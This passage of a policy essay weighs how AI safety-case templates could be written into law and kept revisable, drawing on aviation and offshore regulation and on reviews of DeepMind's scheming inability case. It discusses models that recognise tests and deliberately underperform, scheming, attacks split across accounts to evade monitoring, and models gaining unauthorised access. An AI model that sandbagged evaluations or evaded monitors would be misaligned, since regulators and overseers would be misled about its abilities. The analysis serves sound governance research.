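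These cases give some reason to worry about proxy tasks and pass marks in an AI template, but much less reason to worry about the argument structure, because none of these rules dictated one in the way that a compulsory inability template would. Six cases are also too few to establish a rate, and they are famous partly because something went wrong or somebody found them interesting.

The outdated rules took a long time to fix. In the offshore industry, 15 years passed between the extension of goal-based law in 1977 and the new regulations. In both cases, outsiders had identified the problem well before the rule-makers acted, which suggests that outdated rules are easier to notice than to replace.

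### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that safety cases deserve their reputation even when the rules are up to date. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues that they invite confirmation bias, because an engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will notice the evidence for safety and explain away the rest. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

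Leveson also complains that hardly anyone has measured whether safety cases work. Much of the literature explains how to write them or gives the author's opinion of them.

The Nimrod closely fits the first criticism. Everyone involved believed that the aircraft was safe, and the safety case reached the same conclusion. Haddon-Cave identified a similar cause, describing many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, but he still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

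In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, a consultant with experience of safety-case regimes, finds most of Leveson's conclusions sensible but objects that experienced practitioners already accept them and that mature regimes, such as Britain's, have mostly put them into practice. This objection is fair for offshore oil, where the regulator challenges each case before accepting it. It is less convincing for British military aviation, which produced the Nimrod safety case despite decades of experience with complex aircraft.

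Another reply, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is that if a proper safety case would have saved the Nimrod, then safety cases are crucial, provided that people use them effectively. But whenever a system with a safety case fails, one can say that the case was a bad one, so no accident could count against this defence. To test the method, somebody would have to judge the quality of a set of safety cases before knowing which systems failed, and assurance researchers are still discussing what a suitable study would look like.

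Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, take the problem of bias more seriously than either of those replies. They helped develop structured safety cases and now recommend a stricter version called Assurance 2.0, in which the writers must record and resolve doubts about each step of an argument. That should help, although writers who are sure their system is safe may be quick to resolve those doubts.

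Leveson's point that there is little evidence safety cases work largely stands. Even HSE's offshore evaluation, which is among the better evidence, cannot separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed after Piper Alpha. The lack of evidence weakens one argument for making an AI template compulsory, that safety cases have already been shown to work in other industries. It doesn't show that safety cases fail, and the prescriptive alternative is no better supported.

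AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this only makes sense if the researchers also adopt the practices those industries rely on, such as managing hazards from the start of development to the end of use. Without those practices, AI safety cases would lack what sometimes made them useful elsewhere.

### How far the record applies to AI

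These industries had more time to correct their safety arguments and standards than the AI industry has. The Nimrod's fatal flaws were up to 37 years old when XV230 caught fire, and an aircraft software standard could go 19 years between versions without obvious disaster. Carmakers took most of a decade to move from the first edition of ISO 26262 to widespread machine learning. The central claim of the cyber inability template failed for OpenAI's best models in less than two years. If a committee repaired an AI standard at the speed of ISO/PAS 8800, the new version would cover models that had been out of use for ten years.

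These industries also built narrower systems. An autopilot, for example, has to hold an altitude within a certain range, and its designers know the aircraft, the sensors and the weather it will meet. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers use that knowledge to list hazards, derive safety requirements from them, and check that the finished system meets those requirements. Most of these steps don't work for a general-purpose AI model. Its developer can't list the hazards without knowing where customers will use it, and nobody understands its workings well enough to verify them. Context matters even within aviation. The Military Aviation Authority explains that civil aviation can divide the safety argument between the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. Military flying doesn't, so one operator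 has to be responsible for the whole argument.

Regulators in the older industries had experience to draw on. Britain's nuclear sites have needed safety cases since the 1960s, and HSE already regulated other dangerous workplaces when it took over offshore safety. ONR, the nuclear regulator, now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors, so they can learn from another industry. An AI regulator in its first year would have no earlier cases to compare with a new one, and the developer would usually know far more than the official reading its argument. The regulator could hire inspectors from the older industries, who would recognise a weak argument but would have to learn about language models.

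The last difference is how failures come to light. Aviation investigators examine accidents in enough detail for engineers to tell which step of their method went wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its requirements. The failures have come from the requirements themselves, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. The industry can therefore focus on improving how it sets requirements.

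Some AI failures are just as visible, and the breach of Hugging Face's systems gave developers something concrete to investigate. But when a model recognises a test and hides an ability, there is no accident to investigate, and the resulting safety case looks the same as a sound one. British offshore regulation changed after an accident that killed 167 people, and military aviation regulation after one that killed 14. In both cases, a government could still order an investigation and an industry could still learn from it. The worst AI accidents might leave neither, so waiting for one is not an option.

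## What a fixed template offers, and how to keep one revisable

A legislature that doesn't want to wait for an accident could make a safety-case template compulsory now and try to write the rule so that officials can change it later. Even people who favour safety cases disagree about whether legislatures should do this.

### Turning an argument into a hard standard

Clymer and colleagues advise regulators to start with soft guidelines on how they will judge safety cases, then turn these into hard standards "to the greatest extent possible". Elsewhere in the paper they say "where appropriate", which commits a regulator to much less. They argue that an official who weighs a whole argument may not be objective, whereas anyone can check who has failed to meet a clear-cut requirement. Aviation has such a requirement for navigation systems, which must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10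 nautical miles at a specified reliability.

Clymer and colleagues want regulators to keep the safety argument behind each hard standard and explicitly link the standard to it. Their example is a standard that Anthropic had adopted. The company promised specific measures to secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. The argument behind this standard is that a model is probably safe if it can't copy itself, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors its actions on the servers well enough.

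Setting the standard beside the argument shows that they don't quite match.

| Can the model copy itself? | Are the weights secure? | Is the monitoring good enough? | Meets the standard? | Does the argument show it is probably safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the last row, the company meets the standard, but the argument doesn't support releasing the model, because the standard leaves out monitoring. Anthropic had other commitments, so this may not have been a real gap in its policy. But an inspector who had only the standard couldn't notice the omission.

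Feakins and colleagues object that turning safety cases into hard standards defeats their purpose. Such standards are rigid, while a safety case should change with the system from the start of development until its retirement. The justification for safety cases comes from goal-setting regulation, which values flexibility and arguments suited to their context. A regulator that prescribes the argument removes that flexibility.

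The two sides are closer than they may seem. Feakins and colleagues would also like industry standards for parts of the problem. They suggest AI equivalents of safety integrity levels, which set how much a safety measure must reduce a risk, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about these levels. Both groups could therefore accept a measured requirement for the security of a model's weights. They disagree about whether a regulator should also prescribe the reasoning that leads from the measurements to the conclusion that the model is safe.

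Feakins and colleagues seem right about the reasoning. But the measurable parts, such as pass marks and named tests, are the easiest to make into hard standards and the quickest to go out of date. A regulator that wants objectivity therefore needs a way to keep updating them.

### What a fixed format is good for

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for a fixed format, though that wasn't their aim. They reviewed a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend.

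Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's safety case, praised it as unusually explicit but couldn't find a definition of "severe harm". They had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether anyone had used the case to make a decision. A compulsory form with a heading for each of these points would have exposed the gaps quickly. The reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

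A fixed format can also protect companies from inconsistent officials. The Hazards Forum, a British body concerned with industrial risk, reports that inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and that operators who ask for clarity sometimes hear that only a court can settle the point. Standard assessment methods also save the regulator from learning a new method for each company.

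Discretion also makes officials easier to pressure. If a minister calls to say that a release is in the national interest, an official can defend "the score is above the limit" more easily than "I found the fourth section unconvincing".

Distrust of companies is another reason to want hard rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for mandatory, enforceable safety standards set by the government and for compulsory independent audits. They wrote that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on product safety. The letter doesn't mention safety cases, and a law that set only a goal could meet its demands if officials could reject a bad argument. But companies would still choose their own tests under such a law, and people who distrust them this much would probably want the government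 to choose at least some.

Timing makes the choice harder. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too soon may entrench a poor policy and waiting may leave serious risks unaddressed. They are clear that waiting is dangerous, since models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The case for adopting a template early depends on how quickly officials can repair it. Suppose a template prevents 3 units of harm a month while its assumptions hold, but causes 2 units a month, through false reassurance, once one of them has failed. If the first assumption fails after a year, the template has prevented 36 units of harm, so adopting it early was worthwhile only if officials repair it within the next 18 months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a legislature that can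 revise quickly can act sooner with less risk.

### Does writing a safety case bias the writer?

Greenblatt, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, doubts that safety cases should be the main thing companies publish. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to think less clearly about how it might be dangerous. Greenblatt expects this to be worse in AI because a company that couldn't make a good case would very likely proceed anyway, and would want the document to look as good as possible. Companies are also unlikely to write cases that hold up for the worst dangers. Because people disagree so much about those dangers, Greenblatt thinks collecting evidence is more useful than defending a conclusion.

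Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that covers misbehaviour by models, security failures, whether the company kept its commitments, what its employees think about the risks, and where the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger. The report wouldn't have to include an estimate of how large the risk is. Outside reviewers with no conflicts of interest would comment on the report and on whatever the company had redacted.

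The obvious reply, which Greenblatt sets out, is that if developers have to argue for safety and can't, the natural conclusion is that they should stop, whereas if critics have to prove danger and companies control the evidence, it is that everything can go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, but predicts that they would respond with bad safety cases, and that pointing out how bad they were wouldn't be enough to trigger strong action.

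This prediction is persuasive when nobody can stop a release. It is weaker under a licensing law like one now before Congress, because the licensing office could refuse a licence simply by finding the argument inadequate. The bias would remain, though, and might grow, because more money would depend on the document. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, doubted that calling the document a risk report would change much of what researchers wrote. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would be fairly easy to give two teams the same evidence and ask one for a safety case and the other for a risk report.

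Greenblatt would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where other people can criticise it. A compulsory template could do something similar by requiring developers to include the evidence against their own claim.

### The goal in law, the template in guidance

The American rules for small aircraft, known as Part 23, show how to separate a lasting goal from methods that change. AOPA's *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance* says that redrafting them took a decade. The new version, which took effect in 2017, states the results a design must achieve and leaves the methods to standards written by ASTM International. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts these standards by publishing a notice.

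In 2018, the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* listed the first batch of 63 methods, drawn from 30 ASTM standards. The FAA accepted 46 as published and changed the other 17. It described them as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying. The FAA accepted updated versions in two May notices (FAA, 2024; FAA, 2025), and the next list, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (FAA, 2026), took effect in November 2026.

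Updates every 12 to 18 months would be slow for AI, though they are impressive for a rule that took ten years to rewrite. If the first of a template's assumptions to fail does so after 12 months on average, a template revised at this pace would contain a failed assumption between 37 and 48 per cent of the time.

According to an entry in the 2026 list, the FAA accepts a guide to calculating an aircraft's electrical load on condition that the reader replaces "should" with "must" throughout. A regulator may likewise turn recommendations in an AI template into requirements, even if researchers carefully worded them with "should" and "where possible".

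The design also depends on officials who know how to judge whether a goal has been met. *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found delays and other difficulties in the FAA's first reviews under the new rules. Staff were slow to review both the ASTM standards and the methods that applicants proposed themselves. AINonline (2020) reported that inspectors were unsure how to apply the new approach, and that the auditors wanted better training and a way to tell whether the changes were working. The FAA had these problems despite decades of experience with aircraft. Unsure inspectors will probably fall back on the published method, which makes optional guidance mandatory in practice.

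### A route for a different argument

The FAA's words "not the only means" are of little use to a company unless someone has to consider its alternative. European aviation law has a procedure for this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* that its published methods are not binding, but authorities must recognise anyone who follows them as complying with the law. A company may propose another method to its national authority. According to the Polish Civil Aviation Authority's *Alternative Means of Compliance*, the authority then studies the documents, inspects the company if necessary, and tells it whether it may go ahead. It also notifies EASA and the other member states of any method it approves.

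The approval covers only that company, and EASA's *Can competent authorities approve alternative means of compliance (AltMOC)?* says that anyone else who wants to use the same method must apply individually. This makes sense for airlines because a method that suits one fleet may not suit another. But it would be wasteful for five AI developers to each establish from scratch that a control argument is an acceptable kind of argument. An AI regulator could approve the form of the argument once, for everyone, and then check whether each developer's evidence supports it.

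Small changes can also trigger the procedure. According to EASA's *What are alternative means of compliance (AltMoC)?*, adding or deleting fields on a published form can count as an alternative method, but editorial changes do not. By that test, a developer that added a box about safeguards to the cyber inability template would need approval.

The standard of comparison matters even more. In aviation, the applicant has to show that its method satisfies the rule. If an AI regulator instead asked developers to show that their argument was equivalent to the published template, a developer with a control argument could never do so, because a control argument starts from the premise that the model is dangerous without its safeguards. The law would offer an alternative route that this developer could not use in practice.

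### Expiry dates

A template with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar limit for individual safety cases. Each would cover a fixed period of use, called a deployment window, and the developer would need a reassessment to extend it. Until 2005, British offshore operators likewise had to resubmit their safety cases every three years.

An expiry date on the template puts the work on officials instead. There is no obvious precedent for an expiring safety-case template, but legislatures often put expiry dates on other laws. Congress put them on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, renewed some of those powers repeatedly, and let those lapse in 2020 when it couldn't agree on another extension. Busy officials might renew an AI template every year without reading it, or a political dispute might cause it to lapse while it was still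 useful.

The rules for what happens after a template expires are therefore the most important part of the design. If the duty to show safety expires with the template, a developer with a weak case has good reason to obstruct the renewal. If the duty remains but the template was the only permitted way to meet it, all releases stop. It is better to keep the duty in force and remove only the template's presumption of compliance. Developers would then have to argue for safety from scratch, which is inconvenient enough that they would press officials for a new template.

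The parts of a template can also have different expiry dates. A pass mark might expire after one year and a list of dangers after five, so that officials spend their time reviewing the parts most likely to be out of date.

### Revision when something fails

A trigger starts a revision when a particular event occurs, whatever the date. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor whether a safety case still holds and to revoke the certificate immediately if new evidence invalidates it. For example, users might find a new way around a model's safeguards, or a model that keeps learning after release might pick up a dangerous skill.

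Barrett and colleagues explain why this matters particularly for inability arguments. DeepMind's case depends on the model having little situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. But such awareness is also useful in a product, so the developer is working to build the ability that would invalidate its argument. They conclude that the case should state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

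UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, already calls for developers to measure whether their arguments hold in use. When a measurement shows that an argument has failed, the developer repairs its own safety case, but the template can be repaired only if whoever controls its text also learns of the failure. A rule could require the regulator to review a component of the template within 60 days if an incident shows that the component gave false reassurance, or if two developers report that the same assumption has failed.

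Companies can more easily delay meeting a requirement when its trigger is vague. Greenblatt suggests that full risk reports could become compulsory once AI substantially speeds up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. A commenter asked how anyone would measure this, and could imagine companies putting off the reports for a long time as a result. "The model solves an exercise on this list" is a better trigger because people can check it, although the list will become outdated.

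A trigger works only if someone sees the event that should set it off. A company that would have to stop selling a model if it found a problem has a reason not to look for one, and a model that hides an ability produces nothing to report. Expiry dates apply whether or not anyone sees such an event, which is a good reason to use them alongside triggers.

### Several approved templates

A regulator could approve templates for inability, control and trustworthiness arguments, so that a developer could switch from one to another without waiting for a new rule. Lee and colleagues offer a small library of templates, with patterns for systems whose abilities people are still discovering, for comparing a new system with an existing one, for handling updates, and for showing that a system stays within numerical limits.

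Two kinds of argument hold for the government system for evaluating tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. The comparative argument is that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one, and the threshold argument is that inconsistency stays below 5 per cent. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time on average, and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8 per cent.

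If the AI had been inconsistent 4.5 per cent of the time, it would have failed the comparison but passed the threshold. Lee and colleagues use the two arguments together, so they would have caught the failure, but a regulator that accepted either argument alone would let the developer choose the test its AI passes.

Suppose a regulator accepts three templates that fail independently. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being out of date, all three will be out of date only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if each would wrongly pass a dangerous model 5 per cent of the time, a developer that can try all three would get such a model passed about 14 per cent of the time. In reality, templates share tests and assumptions, so both the benefit and the risk of having three would be smaller. The regulator can limit the risk by making developers name their template before they see any results and explain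 any later switch.

### A report that argues the other side

Clymer and colleagues propose putting AI systems "on trial" by having the regulator read a third-party team's risk case alongside the developer's safety case. They want several rounds of argument, some in-person discussion, and enough public money for the critics that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

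The UK Ministry of Defence did reject risk cases, as Feakins and colleagues object, but the kind it rejected was meant to be an improved safety case, not a case written by an opponent. Haddon-Cave had recommended that the ministry keep the safety case, bring it in-house, slim it down and rename it a "Risk Case", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety.

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the Nimrod review, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009). It turned down the other four, including the new name. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records the ministry's reason, that name changes would add confusion and "the intent will be achieved without the name change". The decision therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a separate opposing report would work.

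Barrett and colleagues' review is a much better precedent. Besides looking for gaps, they wrote three "counter-cases" against DeepMind's argument:

- The tests don't justify the claim, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging.
- Human oversight is a weak defence, because AI systems work faster than people can check them and reviewers get tired or trust the machine too much.
- Tests of the finished model are not enough without evidence about how the organisation built it and how it manages risk.

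They also disputed a premise on which the whole case rests, that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure needed stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion definition of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure cost more than that in Britain alone, by one estimate. Both incidents show that one change to the right system can do enormous damage before anyone steps in, though because they were accidents, they don't show that a model could carry out a deliberate plan unnoticed.

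The review took six people about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months of work, and covered only one round of argument. At METR's current estimate, AI time horizons would nearly double in those three months. A shorter review by full-time staff would help. OpenAI's internal dissenting report is even quicker, but a company employee writes it.

A report that argues against the safety case can also ossify. If critics learn that regulators respond to three objections, they will raise those three every time. The rule that calls for the report should therefore leave its form open, even if the safety case must follow a fixed template.

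### Continuous updates

A safety case can change whenever the model does. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases sat on shelves once written, and Lee and colleagues' pattern for updates is meant to prevent this. After each update, the developer argues that the system "remains acceptably safe". To support this, the developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from live use are within limits it announced in advance. A log records who approved the change.

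Comparing each version with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model behaves safely on 95 per cent of 400 test prompts, and each update lowers the true rate by one percentage point. In a test of this size, a one-point fall is well within the range of chance, so each update would usually pass. After ten updates the model would behave safely only 85 per cent of the time, and every comparison might still have passed. If the developer also compared each version with the original, the decline would probably show by about the fourth update. Lee and colleagues' limits on live measurements could also catch it, provided those measurements cover the same behaviour.

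Continuous updating also changes only the answers in a safety case, not the template's questions. A developer can rerun an obsolete proxy task every night and still learn nothing more about whether the model is dangerous.

### Money for methods with no place in the template

A funder could reserve part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for research unrelated to any component the template requires. In the town with the swings, this would have paid the inventor of the strain sensor to keep working while everyone else studied sandbags. The closest familiar precedent is a 1982 US law that required federal agencies with large research budgets to set aside a share for small companies. It is only a loose guide because it reserved money by type of recipient rather than type of method.

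Barrett and colleagues' third counter-case suggests spending some of the money on evidence about organisations and their processes, which has little place in the current templates. The money could also fund tests that look for hidden abilities without relying on proxy tasks.

Grant money is easy to misdirect. Applicants can describe a slightly different proxy task as a new method, and a panel of proxy-task experts may agree with them. Even a real success may not change the template if no regulator has to look at it. The grant should come with a commitment from the regulator to assess a promising result within, say, six months and to publish its reasons if it doesn't add the method to the template. Researchers were put off unlisted methods because a timely revision was unlikely, and this commitment would make one more likely.

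### One clause, written twice

Here is a short, rigid requirement for an inability argument. Both it and the longer version are invented.

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must fine-tune it on the Authority's cyber exercises and show that it solves fewer than 20 per cent of them.

It is clear, and a court could apply it. It also fixes the argument, the test, the method for getting the model's best performance and the pass mark in two sentences. A revisable version might read:

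> 1. A developer must not release a frontier model, or use it for anything except testing, until it has shown the Authority that the risk of catastrophic cyber harm is acceptably low.
> 2. It may show this by completing the inability template in Annex A, which sets the exercises, the testing methods and the pass mark.
> 3. It may instead use any other argument that satisfies paragraph 1. The Authority must decide within 60 days and publish its reasons, and the developer must wait for the decision.
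> 4. An independent reviewer must write the best case against the developer's argument, and the developer must answer it.
> 5. Every safety case must list observations that would make it invalid. A developer that learns of one must tell the Authority within three days and stop any use that depends on the failed claim.
> 6. Annex A expires after 12 months. If the Authority has not replaced it, paragraph 2 lapses and the other paragraphs remain in force.
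> 7. The Authority may make Annex A stricter at once. Before making it less strict, it must test the same models under the old and new versions, publish both sets of results and wait 30 days.

Suppose a new model solves 65 per cent of the exercises. The rigid clause bars the developer from releasing it, however good its safeguards are. But the developer can still give the model to thousands of its own employees, because the clause covers only release.

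Under the revisable clause, the developer can't use paragraph 2, so it makes a control argument under paragraph 3. It proposes to give 50 vetted companies that defend power grids and hospitals access to the model, to monitor everything they do with it, and to keep the weights on its own secure servers. The independent reviewer shows that an attacker could hide from the monitoring by splitting an attack across several accounts. The developer links the accounts and tests the monitoring again. On day 55, the Authority approves this limited use and refuses a general release. Two months later, somebody steals a customer's password and gets past the monitoring. That is on the list of invalidating observations, so the developer has to report it and suspend access.

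Now suppose another model is just as capable but recognises the exercises and deliberately solves only 12 per cent of them.

| Model | Under the rigid clause | Under the revisable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 65 per cent | No release; unlimited internal use | Limited use, if the safeguards argument succeeds |
| Equally capable, but solves 12 per cent on purpose | Lawful release, which stays lawful | Probably a lawful release, until someone sees the hidden ability in use |

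A sandbagging model may well pass under the revisable clause too, at first, if neither the reviewer nor the testing methods in Annex A expose the sandbagging. But if the developer's list includes "the model completes a harder attack in use than it did in testing", the developer has to act as soon as it learns of such an attack, whereas under the rigid clause the old score would still be a complete defence.

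Even this assumes that the developer can withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, paragraph 5 comes too late. For such models the Authority would need more convincing evidence before release. One example is what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety, which means that the model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task.

### What revisability costs

The longer, revisable clause is harder to obey. A developer subject to the rigid version knows the pass mark before it starts training. Under the revisable one, it might spend heavily on a model and then learn that the Authority finds its argument unconvincing, or that a new annex has lowered the pass mark. The Authority's published reasons would gradually make its decisions more predictable. A transition period would also help, but it would keep a test that doesn't work in use for longer, so it is better suited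 to changes that save effort than to changes that close a dangerous gap.

Uncertainty can also keep companies from using the flexible route. The Hazards Forum points out that the operator alone bears the consequences of a wrong interpretation, so it has little incentive to challenge the regulator's. An AI developer in the same position may complete Annex A even when it has a better argument, because its lawyers consider Annex A safer.

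Regulators need more people too. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each case needs two rounds of review. Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months on one round, so the reviews would take 160 person-months a year, or about 13 full-time reviewers. A real review would probably take longer, because they worked mostly from published documents and didn't have to check confidential evidence. Paying even three times as many reviewers would be cheap by the industry's standards, but there may not be 40 qualified people who are willing to work for a regulator and have no ties to the companies.

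If the office is understaffed, the 60-day limit matters more than anything else in the clause. Here a missed deadline counts as a refusal, so a backlog keeps safe models off the market, and companies will lobby to change the rule. If a missed deadline counted as approval, a company could submit 3,000 pages and be approved because the office couldn't review them in time.

The most serious drawback is that if officials can easily improve a rule, they can also easily weaken it. Companies have more staff than the regulator, know more about their models, and will take part in every revision of Annex A. If a legislature fixes a pass mark in statute, companies at least have to win a public vote to lower it. Paragraph 7 is meant to keep some of that protection by making the annex quicker to tighten than to loosen.

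People will still argue about which changes loosen the template. A new set of exercises might be harder for one company's model and easier for another's, and each company will call the version it prefers stricter. Testing the same models on both versions gives outsiders better evidence than the companies' descriptions, but only if the models don't recognise either set of exercises.
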